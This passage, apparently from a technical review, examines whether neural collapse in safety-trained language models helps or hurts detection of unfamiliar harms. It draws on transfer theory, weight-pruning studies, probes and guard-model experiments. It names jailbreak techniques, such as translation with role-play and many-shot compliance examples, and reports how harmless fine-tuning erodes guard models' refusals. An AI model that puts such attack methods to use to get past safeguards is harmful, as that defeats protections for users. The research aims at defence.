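If collapse extracts what the members of a class have in common, the resulting representations might also suit classes the network has never seen. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, developed a theory of when this happens. They measure the collapse of two classes by their class-distance normalized variance:

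V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

Here Var₁ and Var₂ are the total variances of the two classes, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. V is small when the classes are tight compared with the distance between them.

When V is small, a classifier can learn new classes from a handful of examples each, which is called few-shot learning. Suppose the classifier averages the n examples of each of k new classes and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average. Galanti and colleagues show that its expected error is at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n). With two new classes, five examples of each and V = 0.005, the expected error is at most 9.6%. With V = 0.1, the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the error.

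The remaining step is to show that V is also small for classes outside the training set. The proof treats each class as a single data point, so generalizing from training classes to new ones is like generalizing from a sample to a population. This requires many training classes, many examples of each, new classes drawn from the same distribution as the training classes, and a network that keeps the class means apart. Under these conditions, the gap in V between training classes and new ones shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training classes.

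Experiments on four image datasets tested this with networks trained on between 5 and 60 classes. Networks trained on more classes had smaller values of V on new classes and learned them more accurately from five examples. But on the training classes, V tended to be larger in these networks, because their task was harder. The tightest training clusters therefore tended to occur in the networks that transferred worst, so a tight cluster of familiar harms is not in itself a sign that a model will handle new ones well.

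Later work partly strengthened the theory. Galanti, György and Hutter acknowledged in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transfer Learning via Neural Collapse* (2022) that their first analysis relied on several unrealistic assumptions, which they relaxed. *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2024) also reports that collapse extends to new classes and helps most when there are few examples.

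### Whether two classes are enough

Safety training with a uniform refusal has only two classes, which is far from "many training classes". The relevant terms shrink with the square root of the number of classes, so they are about five times larger with 2 classes than with 60. A network that has learned only one distinction has had little opportunity to learn what makes classes distinct in general.

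It is also doubtful that new classes of harm meet the condition of being drawn at random from the same population as the training classes. Developers choose which harms to include in safety data, and the harms they leave out are likely to be those they didn't think of or considered rare.

The theorem also doesn't match the problem. In the theory, a new class forms its own cluster, and someone then provides a few labeled examples so that a classifier can recognize it. But stalking is a new member of the existing class "harmful", and the model has to refuse the first such request without any labeled examples. The theory could explain why developers can add a new harm to a detector quickly once they know about it, but it doesn't predict that stalking prompts will fall in the same cluster as weapons and fraud.

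A defender of the argument could reply that the relevant classes come from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict tens of thousands of different tokens in a wide range of contexts. That would satisfy the requirement for many classes much better. But then the ability to handle new harms would come mostly from pretraining, and a tight harmful cluster would add little.

Recent work on transfer also weakens the link between transfer and tightness. Galanti (2026) observes in *Directional Neural Collapse* that when a classifier picks the nearer of two class means, only an input's position along the line between the means matters. The relevant quantity is therefore the variance of a class along that line, divided by the squared distance between the means. If the standard deviation along the line is a tenth of that distance, this quantity is 0.01, and at most about 4% of the class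 is closer to the wrong mean, whatever the shape of its distribution.

The widened pair of harmful prompts from the earlier example, at (4, 10) and (4, −10), shows the difference. With the harmless prompts at (−4, 2) and (−4, −2), V is 0.81, far too large for the 2021 bound to be useful. But the variance along the line between the means is zero, and the classifier gets every point right. Galanti reports the same pattern in image encoders that learn without class labels, including CLIP and DINO-v2. During training, the variance along the lines between classes fell while the total variance stayed large.

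This suggests a version of the argument that doesn't need a tight cluster. Suppose that each topic, such as chemistry or finance, includes equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and that the model separates harmful from harmless with very little spread along the line between them. Then a prompt's topic can't change its position on that line much. Galanti proves a general form of this: for two independent, balanced two-way distinctions with equally distant means, a directional variance of 0.01 limits the cosine between their axes to 0.2. If familiar topics barely affect a prompt's position on the harmfulness axis, a new topic may not affect it much either. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, since it covers only the data used to measure the variance. But it suggests that the property that would matter for new harms is a shared axis, however much prompts differ in other directions.

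### Shared weights for producing harmful text

Some of the most direct evidence that harms share a mechanism in language models comes from removing weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that models need to write harmful replies. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, and collected harmful replies from versions they had modified to stop refusing.

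For each weight W, they computed the score

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on a harmful reply, which is high when the model finds the reply improbable. Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(W). For instance, a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −0.5 has a score of −0.1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful reply less likely. The researchers selected the weights with the most negative scores, excluded any that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero.

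This removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. The models became much less able to produce harmful text, even under jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around refusals. Under one attack that translated harmful requests into other languages and added an instruction to play a role, Llama's average harmfulness score fell from 0.238 to 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing random weights of similar size did not have this effect. Some attacks still worked fairly well. When Llama's prompt was filled with 256 examples of harmful compliance, the score fell only from 0.425 to 0.239, and with 16 examples it did not fall at all.

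To test whether harms share these weights, Orgad and colleagues selected weights using one category, such as malware, removed them, and measured the percentage reduction in harmfulness in another, such as privacy violation. They excluded prompts that belonged to both, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. In almost every pairing, harmful output in the second category fell substantially. They had disabled refusals and supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, so the models weren't just refusing more often.

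The researchers attribute much of this organization to safety training. They removed different numbers of weights and compared the drop in harmful output with the drop in accuracy on trivia questions. If harmful output and trivia answers depend on separate weights, removing weights can sharply reduce the first with little loss of accuracy on the second. Safety-trained models showed this separation more clearly than their pretrained versions.

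OLMo 3 7B's published checkpoints show when the separation appears. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, most of the apparent separation depended on refusals and disappeared when the researchers disabled them. The next stage was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor better replies over worse ones. From that stage onward, removing weights also impaired the model's ability to produce harmful text itself. Orgad and colleagues call this change "mechanistic compression", meaning that training concentrates what the model needs for harmful output in a smaller and more separate set of weights.

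This compression is in the weights and concerns producing harmful text. After the removal, the models could still identify harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, although the researchers sometimes had to supply the first words of a reply to get past a refusal. The weights that mattered most for producing, refusing, detecting and explaining harm were largely different. The results therefore show that writing malware and writing hate speech have something in common inside the model, but not that recognizing them does.

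The models had probably also seen the categories in the matrix before. Malware, hate speech and physical harm are standard subjects of safety training, and the experiment left a category out only when selecting weights. A stricter test would leave a category out of safety training and check whether the remaining harms still compress into a cluster that includes it.

### A shared axis without further training

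David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, studied recognition directly. They appended a short instruction to the user's message and trained a probe on the model's representation at the end of the instruction. Nine of their 13 datasets contained malicious messages, such as harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted to hijack a model). For each of these nine, they trained a probe without that dataset and then tested the probe on it.

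Subtracting the average representation of benign messages from that of malicious messages gives a single direction, which can be tested on a malicious source left out of the average. In Gemma-4-12B, this direction separated the left-out source from benign messages with an AUROC of 0.74 when nothing followed the user's message, and about 0.93 when an instruction was added. The directions for individual sources had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 without an instruction and 0.90 with a request to classify the message. That request thus brought scattered directions close to a shared axis without changing the model's weights.

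Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B had little room to improve on this measure, since their AUROCs were already 0.93 and 0.96. In Gemma, any added text, even an irrelevant fact about the ocean, raised the AUROC to about 0.93. Much of the alignment must therefore come from reading the representation after some shared text, rather than from asking the model to classify anything.

The trained probes show more clearly what classification adds. The table shows the average change compared with using no added text. The last three columns show the change in the share of malicious messages a probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of benign ones.

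| Added instruction | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Gemma | AUROC, Qwen | Caught, Llama | Caught, Gemma | Caught, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −9.1 | +17.3 | +4.7 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 | −8.4 | +17.6 | +4.2 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 | +19.6 | +24.2 | +4.5 |

*All changes are in percentage points, with AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100.*

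In Llama and Gemma, asking for a meaningless label, A or B, improved AUROC about as much as asking whether the message was malicious. This is possible because the probe learns what the labels mean from its own training examples. It requires only that malicious messages from different sources differ from benign ones in a similar way in the model's representations. A request to sort messages may lead the model to represent their main differences together at the last token.

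David and Fomin leave open why this happens. The instruction might make any property of a message easier to read, or it might work because maliciousness is already an important distinction in safety-trained models. They suggest testing the same instruction with a probe for something unrelated to safety, such as the type of task. Under either explanation, a shared axis can improve detection without further training or an instruction that mentions harm.

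Naming the harm still matters when false alarms must be rare. Compared with no instruction, the A/B labels reduced the share of malicious messages that the probe for Llama caught at a 1% false-positive rate, while the labels "malicious" and "benign" raised it by 19.6 points. Llama also had the largest gain in AUROC even though its directions were already well aligned, so alignment can't be the whole reason these instructions help.

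The experiment measures how directions line up, and doesn't show whether malicious messages form a tight cluster. The unseen sources also differ from the others largely in the style of attack. A new collection of jailbreaks may contain the same requests about weapons and fraud as the old ones, disguised differently, so success on it doesn't establish that the axis would extend to a new harm like stalking.

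## The case that a tight harmful cluster hurts with new harms

A model can learn to separate known harms from harmless requests without learning what makes a request harmful. Suppose its safety data covers weapons, fraud and drugs. Prompts on these subjects often contain words like "explosive", "counterfeit" or "overdose", so a model can refuse most of these prompts by responding to such words. A user then asks how to find out where a former partner parks after work without her noticing. The request uses the same words as an ordinary question about parking. It is harmful because it targets someone who hasn't agreed to be followed, and the model could fit its safety data without representing that.

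The argument that a tight cluster hurts generalizes from this case. Safety training rewards features that separate known harmful prompts from harmless ones, and features that don't help with this fade as each class contracts. A new harm may differ from harmless text mainly in the faded features. The model, and any detector that uses its representations, would then mistake it for harmless text.

In the following example, collapse affects whether a separate detector can flag a new harm, but not whether the model refuses it. The horizontal coordinate measures alarming vocabulary and the vertical one measures lack of consent. Known harms average 4 on the horizontal axis and harmless prompts average −4. Both groups have a vertical mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stalking prompt is at (−4, 6). If the model refuses only when the horizontal coordinate is positive, it answers the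 stalking prompt whether or not collapse removes the vertical coordinate. If that coordinate remains, a separate detector could flag the prompt, which is six standard deviations from the average harmless one.

If training shrinks the vertical coordinate tenfold, the prompt moves to 0.6 and the standard deviation falls to 0.1, so the prompt is still six standard deviations away. But if the representation also contains unrelated vertical noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the prompt is only about 1.2 standard deviations away, and the detector fails. So collapse mainly affects what developers can add to the model later, such as a detector, and only when it makes a feature too faint to recover.

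### Better separation, worse transfer

Evidence that classifiers lose unrewarded features comes mostly from image networks. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different loss functions. They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the last-layer representations to sort eight other datasets, including flowers and car models. They measured class separation as

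R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

where d_within is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and d_total is the average over all images. R² reaches 1 when all the images in each class point in the same direction.

Ordinary cross-entropy produced the least separation (0.349) and the best transfer on most datasets, while squared error produced the most separation (0.845) and by far the worst transfer. Separation and transfer accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93 across the losses.

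The researchers also varied separation within a single loss by changing its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in angle.

| Temperature | Class separation | ImageNet | Car models | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9 | 62.9 | 93.6 | 91.7 |
| 0.04 | 0.562 | 77.6 | 45.1 | 82.2 | 91.7 |
| 0.08 | 0.770 | 77.6 | 25.7 | 63.2 | 89.3 |

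*The last four columns show accuracy in percent.*

Between the last two rows, accuracy on ImageNet stays the same while accuracy on car models falls by almost 20 points. Similarly, a safety test that covers only familiar harms could miss the loss of features that matter for detecting new ones.

Performance hardly drops on the pets dataset, where 25 of the 37 breeds correspond directly to ImageNet classes. The damage is therefore mainly to classes unlike those in training, such as the car models. Similarly, if a model's safety training included fraud but not stalking, a tight harmful cluster might hardly affect its detection of a new variety of fraud but make stalking harder to detect.

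As in few-shot learning, these classifiers had labeled examples of the new classes. The experiment therefore supports the claim that features fade, but it doesn't show that a model would answer requests involving a new harm.

A year later, Galanti, György and Hutter published a theory predicting that collapse extends to new classes and makes them easier to learn. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran dispute both claims in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They count test data as collapsed only if the variance vanishes as training continues on a fixed number of examples, and they argue that Galanti and colleagues did not show this.

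They also argue that such a collapse would hurt transfer. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups, and every new image lands on one of two points. A classifier for the ten kinds can assign only one kind to each point, so its accuracy can't exceed 20%.

Hui and colleagues ran a similar experiment with CIFAR-10. They trained a network to tell animals from vehicles, saved it at several stages, and fine-tuned each saved version on eight of the original classes. The versions with tighter training clusters ended with lower accuracy. But they had also trained longer, so the result doesn't separate the effects of collapse and training time.

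Tightness on the training data can also be misleading. When the researchers varied the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the smaller sets produced tighter clusters of training images but looser clusters of test images. A small safety dataset could likewise produce a very tight cluster of its own prompts while new harmful prompts scatter. The scattered prompts may retain features a detector could use, but some may fall on the harmless side.

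### Compression in the deep layers

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) investigated where in a network the features disappear by training a linear classifier on each layer of several image networks. In VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a classifier on the seventh layer already reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. The researchers call the remaining layers the tunnel. In these layers, each class contracts toward its center (variability collapse), the centers move apart, and the number of directions with substantial variance falls to about the number of classes (rank concentration).

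The researchers then trained the same kind of classifier on ten classes from CIFAR-100 that the network had not been trained on. In most of their experiments, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and declined in the layers after it.

Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, and their transfer accuracy began to fall at an earlier layer. Training VGG-19 on a much larger dataset with the same number of classes as CIFAR-10 didn't shorten its tunnel. If safety training follows this pattern, a two-way label is a poor choice, and adding more examples of the same harms won't compensate. Short training may not prevent the problem either, since the deep layers of VGG-19 lost most of their dimensions within the first 75 training steps. But VGG-19 started from random weights, unlike a language model in safety training.

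Later work found that the effect is not universal. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 image networks for *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* and compared transfer accuracy near the output with the best accuracy at any layer. Accuracy near the output was less than 80% of the best in 39 networks, and the loss was negligible in four. The number of training classes had the largest effect on this percentage. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images also raised it, from 64% to 78% on average.

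Harun and colleagues also tested widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, and only ResNet-50 had a tunnel. Kornblith and colleagues used ResNet-50 for their main experiments, but they confirmed their main findings on Inception v3. Even without a general rule, *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* reports the trade-off within a single network, where layers with more collapse are better at flagging unfamiliar images and worse at transfer.

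The refusals of safety-tuned language models reflect a very coarse distinction, which strengthens compression. But the models' pretraining data is also far more varied than ImageNet, and that weakens compression. The image experiments don't show which effect matters more.

### When subclasses merge

Weapons and fraud are subclasses of "harmful". Work on contrastive learning examines when subclasses under one label can no longer be told apart, which is called class collapse. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar inputs similar representations and push the representations of other inputs apart. In the supervised form, inputs count as similar if they share a label.

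In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with only two labels, animal and vehicle, then froze them and trained a linear classifier on the ten original classes. The classifier reached 51.8% accuracy. Adding a loss term that pushes images with the same label apart raised accuracy to 77.1%. On CIFAR-100 with 20 broad labels, the same term added only 2.6 points. The researchers explain the difference by arguing that fewer broad classes make collapse easier, which suggests that a single "harmful" label is especially risky.

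Even the lower figure is far above 20%, the most that full collapse would allow, so the subclasses had merged only partly. Cross-entropy may also preserve more subclass structure, since Yang and colleagues recovered the merged CIFAR-10 classes almost completely.

Chen and colleagues also show that subclasses can be hard to recover even from a loose cluster. In their theoretical model, swapping images with the same label doesn't change the loss, so a class can be widely spread with its subclasses thoroughly mixed. Their bound on the error in recovering subclasses depends on the spread within each subclass relative to the spread of the whole class. To apply this to fraud as a category of harm, we would need to know that fraud prompts lie close to one another compared with harmful prompts in general. The spread of the harmful cluster alone doesn't show this.

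*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) derives a condition under which subclasses merge. The paper models each input as the sum of a class feature, a subclass feature, irrelevant features and noise, and it uses a linear network. Every solution that minimizes the supervised contrastive loss maps all training examples of a class to a single point, but some of these solutions separate the subclasses almost perfectly on new examples.

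This is possible because each training example has its own noise. The weights can respond to the subclass feature and use the noise to cancel that response on the training examples. New examples have different noise, so the difference between subclasses reappears.

The solution with the smallest weights, by contrast, ignores the subclass feature, because responding to it would make the weights larger without reducing the loss. In the simplest version of the model, no linear classifier can then identify the subclasses of new examples better than chance. Subclasses therefore merge on new data when training finds the smallest weights that minimize the loss.

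Training may approach that solution slowly. When Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 20 broad labels, accuracy on the 100 original classes rose for about 200 passes over the data and then fell. They conjecture that it fell because gradient descent tends toward simple solutions. Developers can also counteract class collapse. Adding a loss term that ignores labels raised accuracy on the original classes from 26.1% to 41.4%. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives guidelines for choosing training settings that keep the variance within each class above zero.

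The theorem doesn't cover safety fine-tuning, which is much shorter and starts from pretrained weights. A solution close to those weights may keep features that the smallest-weight solution would drop.

The same paper analyzes feature suppression, in which features that are easy to learn crowd out harder ones. In contrastive learning without labels, the smallest-weight solution keeps only the features with the most variance when the representation has too few dimensions for all of them. To test this, the researchers added random bits to CIFAR-10 images as an easy but useless feature. Widening the network, which gave the representation more dimensions, raised accuracy on the original classes from 34% to 77%.

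In safety data, alarming vocabulary could be the easy feature and lack of consent the hard one. Some models refuse harmless prompts that are worded like harmful ones, which suggests that they rely heavily on wording. But the comparison is only an analogy, because safety training uses labeled behavior and language models have thousands of dimensions.

### Unfamiliar inputs that land on a known class

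The claim that new harms stand out in the empty space around tight clusters assumes that the network keeps unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. In research on uncertainty, "feature collapse" means that a network maps an unfamiliar input onto the region of a known class. (Some papers on neural collapse use the same phrase for variability collapse.)

When this happens, a better detector can't help. If h(x) is the representation of an input x, and a stalking prompt x′ has the same representation as a harmless prompt x, then

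s(h(x′)) = s(h(x))

for every score s that a detector could compute from the representation. The detector must flag both prompts or neither.

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, tried to prevent feature collapse with a penalty that applies when the network's output changes too little or too much in response to changes in the input. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, limited how much each layer can stretch its input and used connections that carry the input past each layer. Both methods aim to preserve distances, so that for some constant L greater than zero,

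‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ L‖x − x′‖

Full variability collapse violates this condition, because if two different training inputs of the same class have identical representations, the left side is zero and the right side is not. Partial collapse can satisfy it with a small L. This could help explain why forcing collapse in the early-collapse experiment with ResNets improved detection at first and then made it worse.

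Preserving distances is harder to apply to text, because small changes in wording can change whether a request is harmful. "How can I track my dog without a collar?" and "How can I track my ex without her knowing?" share most of their words. A language model needs to treat them differently because their meanings differ, and a rule that preserves distances between the original texts can't ensure that.

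For text, *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared pretrained language models with fine-tuned versions, using distances between representations to flag unfamiliar text on eight pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. When the unfamiliar text came from a different domain, the pretrained models were nearly perfect, with an FPR95 of 0% in many cases, and they strongly outperformed the fine-tuned versions. So fine-tuning can remove information that distinguishes unfamiliar text. But a new harm seldom involves a change of domain. A stalking request looks much like the other messages a chatbot receives, so near-perfect detection of a new domain is little evidence of how easily a detector would flag it.

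### Fragility under later training

A concentrated representation of harm may also be easier to damage. If a model distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts along only a few directions, later training that disturbs those directions could remove the distinction. This risk concerns how long a model's defenses last, rather than how they respond to new harms.

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested this on three guard models, which are separate models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned each for three passes on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. They then gave the models 20 harmful prompts and searched the outputs for refusals. They classed outputs that neither refused nor complied as ambiguous.

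| Guard model | Refusals | Ambiguous outputs | Distance between harmful and harmless averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% → 0% | 15% → 100% | 12.2 → 0 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% → 15% | 90% → 75% | 12.3 → 10.0 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 65% → 90% | 11.0 → 7.9 |

*Each cell shows the value before and after harmless fine-tuning. The distances come from the last layer.*

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the damage was worst where safety representations were most concentrated. They base this on the share of the change in each model's representations that lay along 32 directions associated with safety. That share was 0.77 for Granite Guardian, 0.65 for WildGuard and 0.51 for LlamaGuard. It measures where fine-tuning changed the models, but the researchers report no direct measure of how concentrated the safety representations were beforehand. Three models are also too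 few to establish a pattern.

The behavioral results are also hard to interpret. LlamaGuard's refusals rose, and 90% of its outputs were ambiguous before any fine-tuning, so searching for refusals may be a poor test of models built to produce labels. Granite Guardian complied with none of the harmful requests after fine-tuning, but its outputs were incoherent and the averages for harmful and harmless prompts coincided, so it may have broken down generally rather than lost only its ability to recognize harm.

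The evidence of damage is stronger for WildGuard. Its attack success rate across four benchmarks of harmful requests rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, as judged by LlamaGuard. The researchers also prevented much of the damage by penalizing changes along the safety directions during fine-tuning. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the 20 prompts and WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%.

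One category, physical harm, got worse under the penalty. WildGuard's attack success rate for it was 0% originally and after ordinary fine-tuning, but 10% with the penalty. The researchers attribute this to having too few physical-harm prompts in the set they used to choose the safety directions. That explanation would fit the worry that protection built from some harms misses others, but the test had so few prompts per category that a single prompt could account for the change.

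### What earlier layers and pretraining may preserve

Features that disappear from the last layer may remain in earlier ones. Kornblith and colleagues found that their nine losses produced similar representations through most of the network, with consistent differences only in the last third. When they fine-tuned the whole network on each new dataset instead of freezing it, the large differences in transfer nearly vanished, with average accuracy between 85.1% and 86.4% for every loss.

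Masarczyk and colleagues found something similar when they trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. The network then performed poorly on the first five. Retraining only the final classifier, on top of the tunnel, raised accuracy on those classes to 56%. A classifier attached directly to the layers before the tunnel reached 74%.

A developer can use this by training a detector on a language model's middle layers. Transformers may also retain more information than VGG networks, because each layer adds its output to the existing representation instead of replacing it. Image networks built this way, such as ResNets, had shorter tunnels than plain ones, though Masarczyk and colleagues leave open whether this design is the reason.

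The features a language model learns in pretraining also offer protection. Hui and colleagues note that networks which see each training example less than once on average don't collapse on their training data, because they never train long enough to fit it. Large language models often train in roughly this way, so pretraining probably leaves them with much richer representations than a small image classifier has. The scarcity of tunnels in popular ImageNet networks indirectly supports this, as does the finding that OLMo's directions for moral content survived fine-tuning.

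Neither reply shows that the model would use the surviving features. If its refusals depend only on alarming words, it will answer the stalking request even when a detector on a middle layer could pick up the lack of consent.

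## Flagging a prompt as unfamiliar versus recognizing it as harmful

Part of the disagreement over tight clusters comes from the word "detect", which covers two tasks. Harm classification labels a prompt harmful or harmless, whether or not its category is familiar. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection only flags a prompt as unfamiliar. A tight harmful cluster can help with one task without helping with the other.

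### The same prompt under both methods

As in the stalking example, known harmful prompts have a mean of (4, 0), and harmless prompts have a mean of (−4, 0) and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a prompt about another new harm is at (1, 3). A classifier with its boundary at x = 0 labels it harmful.

An OOD detector instead measures how far the prompt is from each cluster, in units of that cluster's spread. Suppose it flags anything more than three spreads from both. The new prompt is 5.8 spreads from the harmless mean and 4.24 units from the harmful mean, so the detector's result depends on the harmful cluster's spread, while the classifier's does not. If the harmful cluster is tight, with a spread of 0.5, the prompt is 8.5 spreads away and the detector flags it as unfamiliar. If the cluster is loose, with a spread of 3, the prompt is only 1.4 spreads away and the detector accepts it as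 a known harm.

| Prompt | Position | Classifier | Detector, harmful spread 0.5 | Detector, harmful spread 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harm between the clusters | (1, 3) | Harmful | Unfamiliar | Known harm |
| New harm among harmless prompts | (−3.5, 0.2) | Harmless | Known harmless | Known harmless |
| New harm far from both clusters | (−4, 6) | Harmless | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |
| New harmless request | (−4, 6) | Harmless | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |

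The second row shows feature collapse. The prompt is about half a spread from the harmless mean, so both methods classify it as harmless, no matter how tight the harmful cluster is.

The detector adds protection only in the third row, which has the stalking prompt. But a harmless request for a recipe, written in a language missing from the training data, could land on the same point, and the detector would flag it too. Because a flagged prompt may be harmless, someone has to decide what happens to it.

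The third row also depends on the spread of the harmless cluster, not the harmful one. If harmless prompts had a spread of 3, the stalking prompt would be only two spreads from their mean, and the detector would accept it. If the prediction of one-sided collapse is right, safety fine-tuning should mainly tighten the harmful cluster. That would do little to help detect new harms that land on the harmless side, where a detector is most needed.

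Transfer is a third task, in which developers train a probe on labeled examples of the new harm. This works if stalking prompts differ consistently from other prompts, even if the model answered the first one. Much of the evidence that collapse helps comes from OOD detection, while much of the evidence that it hurts comes from transfer, so both findings can be correct.

### Detection and transfer in one network

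In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan measured both tasks in the same image networks. They trained five networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight outside datasets of images, including flowers, birds, aircraft and pets.

For OOD detection they used an energy score, which depends only on the classifier's outputs. If f_k(x) is the output for class k, the score is

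S(x) = log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

A high score means at least one class responds strongly, so the image is probably familiar. The detection error is FPR95, here the share of outside images that the detector classifies as familiar. The transfer error is the error of a probe trained on each outside dataset's own labels.

In one VGG17 network, layers with stronger collapse tended to be better at detection (R = 0.77) and worse at transfer (R = −0.60) on four of the outside datasets. These correlations don't isolate the effect of collapse, because layers nearer the output differ from earlier ones in other ways.

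The researchers concluded that a single layer can't serve both transfer and detection well, so they built networks with a separate part for each. The main network, or encoder, provides representations for transfer. The projector, two extra layers on top of the encoder, feeds the classifier and is used for detection.

To keep the encoder from collapsing, they add an entropy penalty to the training loss. Entropy here measures how spread out the representations are, and it falls without limit as each class shrinks to a point. The researchers estimate it from the distance between each representation and its nearest neighbor in the same batch of N images, after scaling all representations to length 1:

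penalty = −(1/N) Σₙ log(minᵢ≠ₙ ‖zₙ − zᵢ‖)

A nearest neighbor at a distance of 0.5 contributes about 0.7 to the sum, and one at 0.01 contributes about 4.6. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving close neighbors apart. The projector instead encourages collapse, because its weights are frozen in the symmetric arrangement of NC2 from the start and its output again has length 1.

| Network | Part | NC1 | Detection error | Transfer error |
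|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

*Lower NC1 means stronger collapse. Errors are averages over the eight outside datasets.*

In all five networks, the more collapsed part detected unfamiliar images better and transferred worse, but detection errors were high throughout. A detector that scored images at random would accept 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so ViT-Tiny's encoder, which accepted 90.9%, did barely better than chance. Even the best projector accepted about two thirds of unfamiliar images, and every network accepted at least 98% of the aircraft.

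The two-part design still improved on ordinary training. It reduced VGG17's detection error from 94.9% to 65.1% and its transfer error from 49.5% to 41.9%. For ViT-Tiny, it reduced detection error from 90.2% to 83.2% and hardly changed transfer error.

### Whether tighter always means better detection

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan also trained versions of VGG17 that each differ from the full design in one respect. If collapse alone determined detection, the versions with the lowest NC1 would have the lowest error.

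| Version of VGG17 | NC1 in the projector | Detection error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights frozen too | 0.088 | 69.5% |
| No entropy penalty | 0.260 | 67.5% |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Full design | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| Output not scaled to length 1 | 0.579 | 68.9% |

The first four versions are all more collapsed than the full design and detect worse. The one-layer projector has almost the same NC1 as the full design, but its error is 22 points higher. So the trade-off holds between the parts of one network, but it doesn't predict which of several separately trained networks will detect best.

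Other recent work on images is also divided. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) finds the same trade-off when it varies the temperature of the training loss: higher temperatures improve detection but worsen transfer from the last layers. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that detection got worse under CenterLoss, a training term that pulls each image toward the center of its class. Its own detector combines distances from several layers and scales representations to length 1, which also encourages collapse, but less directly. These results agree with the early-collapse experiments on ResNets, where too much collapse hurt detection. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes some failures of OOD detectors to the compression itself, which makes them miss simple geometric differences between images.

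The choice of score may explain part of the disagreement. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on two main kinds of network, a VGG-13 trained from scratch and a vision transformer (ViT) fine-tuned from pretrained weights. It sorted the outside datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training images.

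No score was best across all models and datasets. On VGG-13, the energy score and the classifier's largest output did best on near datasets, while scores based on the geometry of the representations became more competitive on far ones. On the fine-tuned transformers, no type of score dominated on near datasets, but the leading scores on middle and far datasets mostly measured how much of a representation lies outside the main directions of the training data.

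To connect these rankings to collapse, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how much pairs of trained models differed in their collapse metrics and in their rankings of the 22 scores. The correlation between these differences was 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the network and training method, so models with similar geometry tend to have similar rankings. They describe this as a correlation and leave the causal test, training networks with controlled amounts of collapse, to future work.

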